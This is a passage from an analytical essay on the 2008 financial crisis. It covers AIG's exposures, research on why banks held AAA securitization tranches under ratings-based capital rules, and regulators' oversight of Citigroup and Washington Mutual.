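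The timing of the payments supports the regulators' account of what started the crisis. By the end of August 2008, the swaps had required about $19 billion of cash from AIG, while AIG had provided only $3.3 billion to help its insurers with the lending program. But between 12 and 30 September, borrowers in the program demanded about $24 billion, while collateral on the swaps rose by roughly $13 billion over the whole month. The swaps were the more likely trigger, but the lending program made the rescue much larger and a private solution harder to arrange.

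AIG's lending program began buying mortgage securities in late 2005, just as AIG Financial Products was turning away from subprime CDOs. New York's regulators noticed the purchases in mid-2006 but did not object, because the securities were liquid and rated AAA. Texas regulators discovered them a year later and pressed AIG to wind the program down. In November 2007 Texas officials told the OTS about the problem, including $1 billion of unrealized losses, first in a presentation to AIG's supervisors and then privately. The OTS, the only supervisor with authority to look at both businesses, did not follow up with the Texas officials.

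## Which banks held the rated securities, and whether the rule caused it

The OTS set no fixed capital requirement for AIG, so saving its own capital was not why AIG took on $78 billion of exposure to mortgage CDOs. American banks did have a reason to save capital, and from 2002 the joint rule required them to hold only $1.60 of capital against every $100 of AAA tranches. Most banks still held almost none of these securities, but a few large ones held enough to threaten their survival. Researchers still disagree about how much the rule influenced what banks held.

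### Holdings at the end of 2006

Before 2008, banks did not have to disclose how much they held in highly rated securitization tranches. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much Across Banks?*, estimated the amounts from the quarterly reports that bank holding companies file with the Federal Reserve. These reports sorted securities by risk weight. AAA and AA tranches belonged in the 20% group and A-rated tranches in the 50% group. The two groups also included bonds from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and local governments, so Erel and colleagues subtracted those bonds and treated the rest as highly rated private-label tranches. If a bank reported $10 billion in the two groups and $9.4 billion of that was government-related, they estimated its holdings at $600 million. Corporate bonds had a 100% weight, so they could not distort the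 estimate.

Holdings in the trading book were harder to estimate, because the largest trading banks did not report them by risk weight. The three economists counted all the private-label mortgage securities there, whatever their rating. For CDOs, they had to use figures that four banks reported in June 2008, and they added back the write-downs since 2006. Their broadest estimate also includes all the assets in the banks' conduits, which overstates holdings of the rated securities because conduits held many other kinds of asset. All the estimates include securities backed by credit card debts and car loans, which did fairly well in the crisis.

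The sample was 231 publicly traded holding companies with at least $1 billion of assets. The table gives holdings as a share of total assets.

| End of 2006 | On the balance sheet | Including conduits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 231 | 1.33% | 1.51% |
| Average of the 14 with large trading books | 4.99% | 6.59% |
| Citigroup | 5.75% | 10.67% |
| Bank of America | 1.96% | 5.08% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.09% | 4.25% |

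Even the average in the first row overstates the typical bank's holdings. On the narrowest measure, the median was 0.15% of assets, so a typical bank with $10 billion of assets held about $15 million of these tranches and could have lost all of it without much trouble.

At some large banks, holdings exceeded Tier 1 capital. A portfolio could do so without being enormous, because capital is a small share of a bank's funding. The minimum Tier 1 requirement was 4% of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with an average risk weight of 50% needed Tier 1 capital of only 2% of its total assets. If it kept 5% of its assets in highly rated tranches, a 40% loss on them would equal all the Tier 1 capital it was required to hold.

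On the narrowest measure, the sample's holdings grew from $64 billion in 2002 to $228 billion at the end of 2006. The three largest banks owned half of these holdings, but they also had half of the sample's total assets. Supervisors received the same quarterly reports at the time, so they could have made much of this estimate themselves, though not the part covering CDOs.

After allowing for size and other characteristics, Erel and colleagues found no link between banks' holdings of the rated securities and the usual signs of risk before the crisis, such as high leverage or volatile profits. But between July 2007 and the end of 2008, the shares of the fifth of banks with the largest holdings returned about 14 percentage points less than those of the fifth with the smallest.

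### Securitization as the explanation

Erel and colleagues found that the best predictor of a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches was whether it securitized loans itself. Of the 231 companies in the sample, 49 had done so between 2003 and 2006 and had kept either some of the risk or the job of collecting payments. Other things equal, these companies held 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in highly rated tranches, which is more than the sample average. They did not hold significantly more securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and similar bodies, so a general preference for mortgage bonds doesn't explain the difference. Banks that increased their securitization from one year to the next also tended to add more tranches, although this result was only weakly significant.

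A securitizing bank could end up with tranches because it had not sold them yet, or because its staff understood the product and thought it a good investment. It might also have kept some to reassure buyers. Economists usually expect an arranger to do this by keeping the bottom tranche, but Erel and colleagues thought keeping the top tranche could be more convincing. A bank that kept only the bottom tranche would benefit if loans tended to default together, which is the risk that investors in the top tranche feared. In Coval and colleagues' two-bond example, the bottom tranche fails 19% of the time if the bonds default independently but only 10% of the time if they always default together, while the top tranche becomes riskier.

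The other reason to keep the top tranche was its low capital charge. Dollar for dollar, a bank needed more than 50 times as much capital for the bottom tranche. So the 2001 rule is part of this explanation too, since it affected which tranche a securitizing bank would prefer to keep.

In an earlier version, *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (2011), the same economists said their evidence favoured the reassurance theory over the idea that banks were trying to save capital. By 2013 they had concluded that the data could not distinguish between the various reasons why securitizing banks held more. The 2011 paper also disclosed that large financial institutions had paid Stulz for work related to these securities, including expert testimony, but the estimates come from public reports that anyone can check.

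### Tests for capital saving

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business to reduce required capital without reducing risk by a similar amount. Erel and colleagues reasoned that if this was the main motive for holding tranches, the banks most inclined to do it should have held the most. They looked at banks that sponsored conduits, banks whose leverage rose most around the time of the 2001 rule, banks that could use VaR for their trading books, and banks with little capital to spare. After controlling for size and other differences, they found that none of these groups held significantly more tranches on its balance sheet.

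They also tested other popular explanations. Holdings rose with a bank's size up to about $50 billion of assets and then levelled off, which fits poorly with the theory that the biggest banks gambled because they expected a government rescue. Bonuses and other features of chief executives' pay did not predict holdings. The independence of a bank's risk managers did not predict them either, although this test covered only 61 banks.

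The results are fairly strong evidence against the simple theory that low capital requirements tempted every bank to buy tranches, but weaker evidence about the effect of the rule itself. The holdings data begin in 2002, when the rule was already in force, and every bank in the sample was subject to it. If the rule had prompted only securitizing banks to buy tranches, the whole difference would have appeared to come from securitization. Erel and colleagues accepted that their findings would fit this more sophisticated version of the arbitrage theory.

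### Miller's comparison before and after the rule

In *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (2017), Stephen Miller of the Mercatus Center extended the estimates back to the second quarter of 2001 to compare holdings before and after the rule. He grouped banks by size and by whether they securitized loans. At banks with more than $50 billion of assets, average holdings rose from 24% of Tier 1 capital at the end of 2001 to 104% in the third quarter of 2007. At banks with less than $10 billion, average holdings never exceeded 14%. Miller wrote that the results "do not establish causality".

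For the 2018 journal version, Miller looked for a better way to identify the banks that the rule might have influenced. He obtained banks' letters to the regulators about the proposals and found 17 holding companies with a subsidiary that had commented. He reasoned that a bank that bothers to comment on a rule probably expects to use it. He then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. According to his summary for the Mercatus Center, the commenting group's holdings rose from about 1% of its portfolio to about 7% in early 2007, while the other group's stayed at about 1%. The estimated effect is therefore around six percentage points.

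Miller acknowledged in a policy brief that the commenting banks were also the large securitizers. Private-label securitization grew rapidly in these years, and a bank in that business would probably have accumulated more tranches under any capital rule. His comparison cannot separate this growth from the effect of the rule. It also includes no banks exempt from the rule, so the six points measure how differently two kinds of bank behaved under the same requirements.

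Two quarters of data before the rule are too few to show whether the groups were already moving apart. Some of the early increase may not reflect purchases. Before the rule, a tranche with a 100% weight fell outside the two categories of securities that Miller counted. When the rule gave that tranche a 20% weight, it entered the count, although the bank already owned it. This could have raised the figures in 2002, but it cannot explain a rise that continued until 2007.

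The subtitle of Miller's brief, "How Regulatory Capture Gave Rise to the Financial Crisis", goes well beyond his evidence. The regulators had suggested using ratings in 1994, three years before the first of the letters he collected. In later work he described the letters more modestly, as a way to identify the banks that would use the rule most.

### CDO issuance and the cost of restoring solvency

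Miller later defended his work in FinRegRag's *Yes, Risk-Based Capital Contributed to the Crisis, Can Be Gamed…*. He addressed another objection, that his measure mixed ordinary mortgage securities, which mostly did well, with other products and largely missed CDOs, which did terribly. He had therefore written a follow-up paper on CDOs, which he revised in 2024.

In the first part of that paper, Miller totalled the mortgage and similar CDOs issued each day from 2001 to 2007 and used a statistical method to find when the pace of issuance changed. For the four big American commercial banks that arranged CDOs, the first change came on 17 October 2001, about a week before the regulators made the rule public. For the big investment banks, which were not subject to the rule, it came in August 2002. Miller considered this suggestive evidence that the rule had encouraged issuance.

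This evidence is thin. The method could not place two breaks less than about eight months apart. It also could not place one in the first eight months of the data, so the earliest date it could have found was around September 2001. It found seven breaks in seven years, so one is quite likely to fall near any given regulation. Foreign banks arranged most of the deals worldwide, yet the worldwide total changed pace a day before the total for American commercial banks. Arrangers typically needed six to nine months to gather a CDO's collateral, so work on the deals priced that October had probably begun early in the year. They might have anticipated the rule, since the regulators had proposed the new weights in March 2000, but then the date of the final rule matters much less.

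In the second part, Miller estimated what it would have cost to make each bank solvent again. Suppose a guarantor promises to cover any shortfall between a bank's assets, A, and its debts, D. At the end of the year it pays

max(D − A, 0).

If the bank owes $100 and its assets are worth $90, the guarantor pays $10. If the assets are worth $100 or more, the guarantor pays nothing. The guarantee has the same payoff as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. Miller used deposits as the measure of debt, inferred the value and volatility of the assets from the bank's share price, and valued the guarantee with a standard option formula.

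He compared 11 large holding companies that had commented on the rule with others that had not. The two groups looked similar until the crisis. In the first quarter of 2009, the average cost reached $66 billion for the commenting group and about $0.5 billion for the rest.

The gap is so large partly because the estimates are in dollars and the commenting group included Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase. If two banks are in equally bad condition and one has 100 times the deposits, its guarantee costs 100 times as much. Miller also compared banks that reported CDOs in their trading accounts in 2008 and early 2009 with banks that did not, to see whether CDOs were responsible. All seven banks that reported CDOs were on his list of commenters, and the control variables he lists do not include size. CDOs may well have caused much of the distress, but this comparison would show a large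 gap even if the seven banks differed from the others only in size.

Those CDOs are also hard to connect to the 2001 rule. At banks with large trading operations, the market risk rule set the capital for trading accounts, so since 1998 a bank that meant to trade its tranches had been able to get a charge close to the one the 2001 rule set for AAA tranches.

### Conduits whose losses came back

The evidence of capital saving is clearer for conduits, where banks could choose how to word their guarantees. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2012), in *Securitization Without Risk Transfer*, found that commercial banks set up conduits holding $1.3 trillion of assets. Outside investors bought the conduits' commercial paper, but the banks guaranteed the assets. The banks structured these guarantees in ways that reduced their capital requirements, and banks with less capital did this more.

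Investors lost little when they stopped buying the conduits' paper in 2007, because the banks bore the losses. Banks with more exposure to conduits had lower stock returns. The banks had kept most of the risk but still got much of the reduction in capital requirements that a real transfer of risk would have justified.

In 2012, Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for setting up conduits. They softened this to "an important motive" in the 2013 journal version. Their finding concerns the treatment of liquidity lines more than the rating table in the 2001 rule. According to figures that Miller takes from their work, conduit assets stayed at roughly $600 billion to $650 billion from 2001 to 2004 and then doubled by mid-2007. The growth came after regulators had settled the favourable treatment of conduits, but also during the peak of the mortgage boom.

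Erel and colleagues found that banks with conduits did not hold fewer tranches on their balance sheets than banks without them, so the conduits apparently added to the banks' exposure. Including the conduits raises estimated holdings most for JPMorgan Chase, to as much as about four times the amount on its balance sheet.

### Riskier bonds with the same risk weight

None of the American studies had data on which bonds each bank chose. *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework* (Efing 2016) used such data for German banks from 2007 to 2012. Germany had adopted the Basel Committee's newer standard, which also based capital requirements for these securities on credit ratings. Efing could therefore examine which bonds each bank bought among those with the same risk weight but different yields.

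On average, a bank was 34% more likely to buy a bond if it yielded one percentage point more than another with the same risk weight. For banks close to the 8% capital minimum, the extra yield almost doubled the probability. Banks with capital above 17% showed no such preference. Banks close to the minimum also tended to choose bonds whose ratings looked too generous for their yields, and nine months later a larger share of the loans behind their bonds had fallen into arrears.

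For each €100 invested, the constrained banks were promised €0.25 a year more over the benchmark interest rate than unconstrained banks were, and they needed €4.80 less capital. Efing estimated that their promised return on required capital was about four times as high. The constrained banks valued a generous rating for the capital it saved, as Partnoy's theory of regulatory licences predicts, and do not seem to have been naive about ratings.

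Efing conceded that a correlation between tight capital and high-yield purchases does not prove that one caused the other, but he dealt with the main alternatives fairly well. The pattern remained when he controlled for permanent differences between banks, such as their culture or business model. It disappeared when he replaced risk-weighted capital with the plain leverage ratio. If banks had been gambling because their owners had little to lose, the pattern should have looked much the same on either measure. The larger limitation is that his data begin in 2007, when the boom was ending. He shows how banks behave under ratings-based capital rules, but not that such a rule caused the American build-up.

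Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan studied what American insurers held during the boom, from 2003 to 2007. According to Miller's summary, they found that insurers closer to their minimum capital held more securitized debt in the accounts where capital rules applied. Efing describes the same research as finding that life insurers hurt by low interest rates in the early 2000s mostly bought highly rated securities. The two descriptions are compatible, because losses would have left an insurer with less capital to spare. Insurers followed state regulators' capital rules, so the 2001 rule for banks cannot have caused these purchases, but the state rules also relied on ratings.

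### One rule, very different banks

In their 2011 book *Engineering the Financial Crisis*, Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argued more broadly that competing banks normally act on different ideas about what is safe, so when one idea proves wrong, only some banks suffer. A capital rule rewards all of them for acting on the regulators' idea, and if that idea is wrong, many banks make the same mistake at once. Friedman and Kraus thought bankers had accepted lower yields on AAA tranches because they wanted safety as well as lower capital requirements.

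Erel and colleagues' results support part of this account, since banks with large holdings had not generally been taking more risk before the crisis. Efing's results do not, because the constrained banks he studied wanted both capital relief and yield, and accepted worse loans to get them.

The differences between banks are a bigger problem for the theory that the rule caused these holdings. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase were both huge banks that securitized loans and had the same risk weights, yet Citigroup held about five times as much of the rated securities relative to its assets. The rule reduced the capital banks needed to hold against AAA tranches, but it left each bank free to refuse them, and most smaller banks held almost none.

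Friedman and Kraus could reply that a shared error among a few of the largest banks was enough to cause a crisis, because three companies owned half the assets in the sample. This defence is reasonable, but it shifts the explanation from the rule to whatever distinguished those few banks from the rest.

The rule required the same capital for each $100 of AAA tranches, whether they made up 0.1% of a bank's assets or 10%. Two banks could therefore have the same requirement per dollar invested but face very different risks from a fall in house prices. To notice the difference, a supervisor had to look at the size of each bank's holding as well as its rating.

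### Did the rule create demand or steer it?

The 2001 rule probably did not create the demand for these securities. It did not apply to UBS, AIG or the American investment banks, so there would still have been many large buyers if the four bank regulators had never adopted it.

There is better evidence that ratings-based capital rules steered demand. German banks with little spare capital bought the higher-yielding bonds within each risk weight, American insurers with little spare capital held more securitized debt, and American banks designed their conduit guarantees around the capital rules. In each case, the institutions with the least capital to spare responded most, as we would expect if they were trying to save capital.

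It is unclear whether the 2001 rule caused American banks to hold more rated tranches on their own balance sheets. The rule probably made securitizing banks more willing to keep AAA tranches, since it required much less capital for them than for the bottom tranche. But those banks' holdings might have grown almost as much without the rule, because the securitization business was growing, and Erel and colleagues found no sign that banks short of capital held more. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need records of the individual securities that American banks bought before and after 2001, like those Efing had for Germany.

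## What examiners saw, and where supervisors disagreed

Researchers who studied banks' holdings lacked records of the individual securities, but examiners could ask to see them. The examiners' letters and memos, many of which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later collected, help show whether supervisors overlooked the same risks. At Citigroup, examiners from two agencies mostly missed the same danger. At Washington Mutual, a large thrift, the FDIC was more worried than the OTS for years, but its concern made very little difference.

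### Citigroup's controls in 2005

The New York Fed and the OCC both looked at relevant parts of Citigroup about two years before the losses. The New York Fed's *Discovery Review of Citigroup's Complex and Illiquid Products* (August 2005) described how Citigroup checked the value of assets that rarely traded. Staff who were independent of the traders compared some values with outside prices, tested others with models and used alternative procedures for the rest. A monthly report covered any values they could not verify.

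These controls could not correct a poor choice of comparison. Barnes (2010), a former Citigroup risk manager, testified that before late 2007 the bank valued its super-senior CDO tranches by looking at recent deals for similar AAA-rated tranches. It therefore generally carried them at full value until the end of June 2007. An independent checker who repeated the comparison would have got the same answer, because the bank chose similar tranches partly by their rating.

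Supervisors were also busy with other problems. In September 2005 the New York Fed wrote to Citigroup about the bank's compliance with a 2003 agreement on its controls. The Fed promised to monitor Citigroup's reviews of "franchise risk", meaning threats to its reputation, and its reporting of credit risk (Hill 2005, *A review related to Citigroup's compliance*).

That autumn, examiners from both agencies visited the London business that traded slices of credit risk. In *Citibank London Correlation Book* (2005), one examiner wrote that the desk tended to keep the risk of the bottom and super-senior slices and pass on the risk in between, and that its new model did not capture super-senior slices well. The London branch built up most of its $6 billion super-senior exposure after this warning. But the examiners were describing a technical weakness in a trading model, not predicting that American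 home loans would default together.

According to the New York Fed's *Citibank European Structured Credit Derivatives Target Exam* (2005), the London business ran daily scenarios for changes in correlation and credit spreads. It also had a procedure for breaches of risk limits, which began by asking the traders whether the breach was real. Such a procedure cannot apply to a position that has no limit, and the OCC later found that one of Citigroup's CDO desks had no limit on super-senior tranches.

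On 3 April 2007, New York Fed staff planned to tell Citigroup that its supervisory ratings had not changed since the previous year. The meeting outline, attached to an email in Freier (2008), *Question on Citi COIC matter*, listed the parent company's ratings as 2 for risk management and 1, the best score, for financial condition. The OCC was a little less comfortable. It cut Citibank's capital rating for 2006 because of falling leverage ratios, but only to a 2, a rating that did not signal serious concern. The agencies were rating different companies, so their ratings did not strictly contradict each other.

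### The OCC's letter of February 2008

The OCC sent its conclusions to Citigroup's new chief executive, Vikram Pandit, on 14 February 2008. Its examiners had reviewed the board's papers for 2007, the super-senior tranches and the liquidity puts. The OCC's *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008) criticised the bank for "over-reliance" on credit ratings and for not considering whether they suited particular products or reflected the true risk of the collateral.

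The OCC put more weight on Citigroup's desire for income and high industry rankings than on credit ratings. The bank had originally planned to sell the CDOs it created, but later kept large parts of them. It kept the super-senior tranches because selling or hedging them would have reduced its income.

The letter also shows how differently parts of one bank handled the same kind of asset. One American CDO desk had limits on super-senior tranches, but a desk that traded correlation in asset-backed securities had none. When the correlation desk asked for new limits for a change of strategy, risk managers "stood down" because senior business managers supported it. The mortgage trading desk, which had more experienced staff, managed its risks actively and escaped significant losses. All three desks could see the same ratings, so the ratings alone cannot explain why some did much worse.

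Citigroup's directors heard during 2007 that the group had much less subprime exposure than its competitors. The claim was based on the consumer bank, which had avoided the most aggressive lending, and left out the investment bank. In 2010, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked the company why it had announced $13 billion of subprime exposure on 15 October 2007 when a figure presented to its board was $55 billion. The larger figure included $16 billion of super-senior tranches and $27 billion of liquidity and similar puts. A supervisor with a complete list of positions could have found the missing $42 billion without a better model of house prices.

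The OCC wrote all this after the losses, and some of the criticism also applies to supervisors. In the letter, the OCC complained that Citigroup had turned from controlling risk to expanding once regulators lifted restrictions on big acquisitions and ended formal and informal agreements with the bank. The OCC later said that it began documenting the weak risk management only in mid-2007.

Even in February 2008, the OCC judged Citigroup's CDO valuations partly by what other banks were doing. It accepted the bank's main method as within the range of market practice, but told the bank to take account of a second method, which started from the value of the underlying mortgage securities. Some Citigroup staff preferred the second method, which would have produced larger write-downs.

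John Dugan, the Comptroller of the Currency, went further in public that year, while the capital rule his agency had helped write in 2001 was still in force. In an OCC statement, he said there was "really no excuse" for large banks to rely solely on ratings, and that regulators should not do so either.

### Eleven firms, different answers

Other firms had been much more suspicious of the same securities. In autumn 2007, supervisors from five countries, including the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the SEC, began comparing 11 of the largest banks and securities firms. The FDIC and the OTS did not take part. The supervisors sent a questionnaire, met senior managers in November, and discussed their findings with the industry in February, when five more firms joined. Their report, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008),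 came out on 6 March, ten days before JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns.

The biggest losses came from concentrated holdings linked to subprime mortgages, especially super-senior CDO tranches. Most of the firms entered the crisis with capital well above their requirements, so a high capital ratio did not predict which ones would lose money. The supervisors found clearer differences in how the firms were run.

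| Practice | Firms that did better | Firms that did worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuing complex securities | Doubted the ratings and assessed the underlying assets themselves | Kept super-senior tranches at or near full value and sometimes relied passively on ratings |
| Sharing information | Senior managers discussed risks across the whole firm | Business lines often made decisions in isolation |
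| Planning for cash needs | Charged each business for the cash it might need in a crisis | Often ignored or underpriced this cost |
| Measuring risk | Used several measures, sometimes including the plain size of positions | Depended on a few measures with outdated assumptions |

The few firms that had their own models for super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 could start selling or hedging while it was still affordable. When prices became uncertain, some of the better firms sold a small part of a holding to see what it would fetch. They also watched for disputes over the value of collateral, like the one between AIG and Goldman Sachs. Some cut back on CDOs because defaults were rising in their consumer lending. At Citigroup, by contrast, the consumer bank's caution had reassured the board about the whole group.

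The study also found that firms that did worse tended to calculate VaR for super-senior tranches from the price history of AAA corporate bonds, a shortcut that could explain UBS's low figures. The 11 firms reported between two and 16 exceedances in the third quarter of 2007. When they recalculated VaR with newer market data, most got figures 30% to 80% higher.

This is good evidence that some firms did not share the blind spot, but weaker evidence that in-house valuation saved the better firms. The supervisors already knew who had lost money when they judged each firm's practices, and they did not publish the firms' names or statistics linking practices to losses. Firms that valued CDOs themselves also tended to communicate better and plan more carefully, so it is hard to isolate the effect of in-house valuation. The comparison also stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis,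 and some firms that looked well managed then may have looked much worse by September 2008.

The study is rather awkward for the supervisors because it shows that some firms had identified the main risks by mid-2006. The agencies oversaw both cautious and optimistic firms, so even without their own CDO model they could have noticed then that large firms disagreed widely about the same type of security, and asked why. They compared the firms' views only after the losses had begun.

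### The FDIC and the leverage ratio

Supervisors had one simple check on ratings and models, the leverage ratio. The FDIC fought to keep it during the negotiations over Basel II, the Basel Committee's newer capital standard, which let the largest banks base much of their capital requirement on their own estimates of risk. If those estimates were too optimistic, the requirement would be too low, and the leverage ratio would provide a floor. The FDIC had a direct interest in keeping that floor because its insurance fund had to pay when a bank failed. American regulators kept the ratio when they adopted Basel II in late 2007.

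The leverage floor mattered because it applied even if nobody challenged a rating. Under the 2001 rule, a bank that held only $100 of AAA tranches had $20 of risk-weighted assets, so it needed $2 of total capital to meet the 10% threshold for a "well capitalized" bank. The 5% leverage threshold required $5.

But the ratio counted only assets on the balance sheet. Citigroup brought about $25 billion of the CDO assets behind its liquidity puts onto its books only in December 2007, as an alternative to having investors exercise the puts, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures* (2008). Until then, the ratio excluded them. Supervisors also can't use the ratio to detect that a bank is making bad loans, because it ignores risk.

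### Two scores for Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu) had made many bad loans. It was the largest thrift the OTS supervised, with more than $300 billion of assets, and supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income. The FDIC insured its deposits. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, reconstructed how the OTS and the FDIC had each scored the bank.

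The OTS used CAMELS, the standard supervisory rating, which runs from 1 (sound) to 5 (extremely unsafe). The FDIC also graded large banks from A to E by the risk they posed to its deposit insurance fund.

| Period | OTS rating | FDIC risk grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 to early 2004 | 2 | B |
| Mid-2004 to early 2007 | 2 | B/C |
| Mid-2007 to the end of the year | 2 | C |
| First quarter of 2008 | 3, from 27 February | D |
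| Second quarter of 2008 | 3 | E |

The FDIC's grade for WaMu began to worsen almost four years before the OTS changed its rating. In 2005, FDIC staff wrote that WaMu was riskier than its balance sheet suggested, because it was expanding in subprime and home equity loans and had persistent problems with its lending standards. But they were not very alarmed, since borrowers were still paying and WaMu was selling some of the loans. Until 2008, the FDIC also thought a CAMELS rating of 2 was appropriate.

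Open disagreement began in May 2008, when the OTS was planning to keep WaMu's rating at 3. The FDIC believed WaMu needed another $5 billion in capital to withstand future losses. It based this estimate on a model it had developed in 2007, after the near-collapse of the mortgage lender Countrywide, to assess banks' capital needs further ahead than its usual analysis did.

The FDIC formally argued for rating WaMu a 4 on 11 August. Regional officials from the FDIC and the OTS met on 28 August and failed to agree. When the FDIC took the dispute to Washington on 8 September, the OTS's chief operating officer replied that the regional offices should finish their own procedure first. The FDIC told WaMu's new chief executive about its view two days later. Both agencies agreed on a 4 on 18 September, and the OTS closed the thrift a week later.

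Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion from WaMu in the eight days after Lehman's collapse. The FDIC sold WaMu to JPMorgan at no cost to the insurance fund, but it had estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to wipe out the fund.

OTS examiners spent about 30,000 hours a year at WaMu from 2005 onwards and made 545 findings between 2003 and 2008, including repeated criticisms of its lending. They still rated its assets satisfactory until February 2008. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed a culture of deference to management and a habit of letting short-term profits excuse risky lending. It also suspected conflicts of interest. In a May 2007 email, the OTS's director called WaMu's chief executive his "largest constituent", according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*.

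The WaMu case also shows that credit ratings cannot explain the whole crisis. WaMu failed mainly because of home loans it had made or bought and kept. At the end of 2007, 47% of the home loans on its books were "option ARMs", which let borrowers pay less than the monthly interest and add the rest to their debt. OTS examiners could read the loan files themselves, so they did not have to rely on a rating agency's opinion. WaMu also remained "well capitalized" until the day it closed, even by the leverage ratio, so a capital rule without credit ratings would probably not have saved it.

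### Why the FDIC's doubts had so little effect

The FDIC gave WaMu its own grade and had its own money at stake, but it needed the OTS's cooperation to learn more about the bank. Under their 2002 agreement, the FDIC could send extra examiners only if WaMu had a rating of 3 or worse, was short of capital, or was clearly deteriorating. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC had to prove the risk was high before it could get the information needed to measure that risk.

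In 2005 the OTS let FDIC examiners into WaMu but kept them away from its subprime affiliate. The OTS refused the FDIC's next request, in September 2006, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with any of the OTS's findings. The FDIC conceded this but replied that the agreement did not make disagreement a condition of access. The FDIC was right to object, because a second supervisor's opinion is of little use if it must be formed before seeing the evidence. The OTS granted the request two months later, with restrictions.

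The FDIC also could not charge WaMu for the risk it saw, because deposit insurance premiums depended on the CAMELS rating and capital ratios, not on the FDIC's own grade. WaMu therefore paid nothing from 2003 to 2006, when the law barred premiums for banks in the safest category. From 2007 to mid-2008 the FDIC assessed WaMu $216 million, but a credit granted by Congress reduced the bill to $51 million.

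From 2007, the FDIC's premiums for large banks in the safest category also depended on their ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The FDIC considered raising WaMu's premium for the third quarter of 2007 but decided not to, partly because the agencies had just downgraded WaMu, which would raise the premium automatically. It therefore relied on the agencies for part of its pricing, even though it had been recording its own concerns since 2004.

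Formal enforcement was slow as well. The FDIC normally had to recommend action to the OTS, give it 60 days to respond, and then ask its own board, which included the OTS director, for permission to act. FDIC officials briefly considered this route in 2008 but decided it would be easier to persuade the OTS to lower the rating.

### The 2006 guidance on risky mortgages

The regulators had also tried to deal with the loans directly. In December 2005 they proposed joint guidance on "nontraditional" mortgages, including option ARMs. A central question was which monthly payment lenders should use to decide whether a borrower could afford the loan. The regulators wanted lenders to use the full payment. WaMu projected that payments on its option ARMs would rise by an average of 60% once the minimum-payment period ended.

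Many lenders objected that the proposed guidance would be too restrictive, and the regulators did not issue the final version until autumn 2006, after lenders had made most of that year's loans. The guidance was a promising alternative to ratings because it concerned the borrower's ability to pay, which examiners could check from a sample of loan files. But each agency was responsible for applying the guidance to the firms it supervised.

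In February 2007 the FDIC asked to review WaMu's loan files to see whether the thrift was following the guidance. The OTS refused and did not plan to check compliance itself. It considered reading loan files part of an examination, which was its own job, and not part of the FDIC's assessment of risk to the insurance fund. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General later found that lax lending standards had contributed significantly to WaMu's failure.

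## Shared tools or shared beliefs as the cause of the common error

OTS examiners could read Washington Mutual's loan files for themselves and still misjudged the thrift. Cases like this support the rival explanation that shared beliefs caused the common error. Supervisors, rating agencies, banks and investors may all have thought a national fall in house prices very unlikely. If so, independent tools would have produced much the same error, because they would all have relied on that forecast.

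A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose four supervisors each miss a risk 20% of the time, independently. All four miss it 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. Now suppose they share an input that fails with probability s and a belief that is wrong with probability b, and that either failure makes all four miss the risk. If the two failures are independent, the chance that all four miss it is

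1 − (1 − b) × (1 − s) × (1 − 0.2⁴).

The table uses 10% for the input and 5% for the belief.

| What the four supervisors share | Chance that all four miss the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| The input | 10.1% |
| The input and the belief | 14.6% |
| The belief | 5.2% |

Removing the shared input helps a lot, but all four supervisors would still miss the risk about 5% of the time, and doubling their number to eight would hardly reduce that. In practice, failures of the input and the belief overlap, because ratings rested partly on the same view of house prices. If the input always failed when the belief was wrong, and still failed 10% of the time overall, all four would miss the risk 10.1% of the time with the input and 5.2% without it.

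### What analysts expected of house prices

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the forecasting problem in two. If f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time, then

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. Anyone who failed to foresee the wave of foreclosures got at least one of them wrong.

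To test the first term, the economists estimated default models on data that ended in 2004, then fed in the house prices that followed. For subprime home buyers in Massachusetts, a model based on loans from 2000 to 2004 predicted about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 on loans made in 2004, and 63% of those on loans made in 2005. A version with data back to 1990 predicted only a third of the foreclosures on the 2005 loans. So a forecaster who knew the path of prices could have predicted a large increase in foreclosures, though the size of the predicted increase depended on the model.

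Gerardi and colleagues then read what analysts at five large banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. One report from August 2005 gave probabilities for five possible paths of house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) identify the bank that produced it as Lehman Brothers in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on a subprime pool |
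| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1% to 6% across the top three scenarios |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices did slightly worse than in Lehman's meltdown scenario, and later estimates put the losses on similar mortgage pools at 17% to 22%. Lehman's analysts were about right on how large losses would be if prices fell that far, but they badly misjudged how likely such a fall was.

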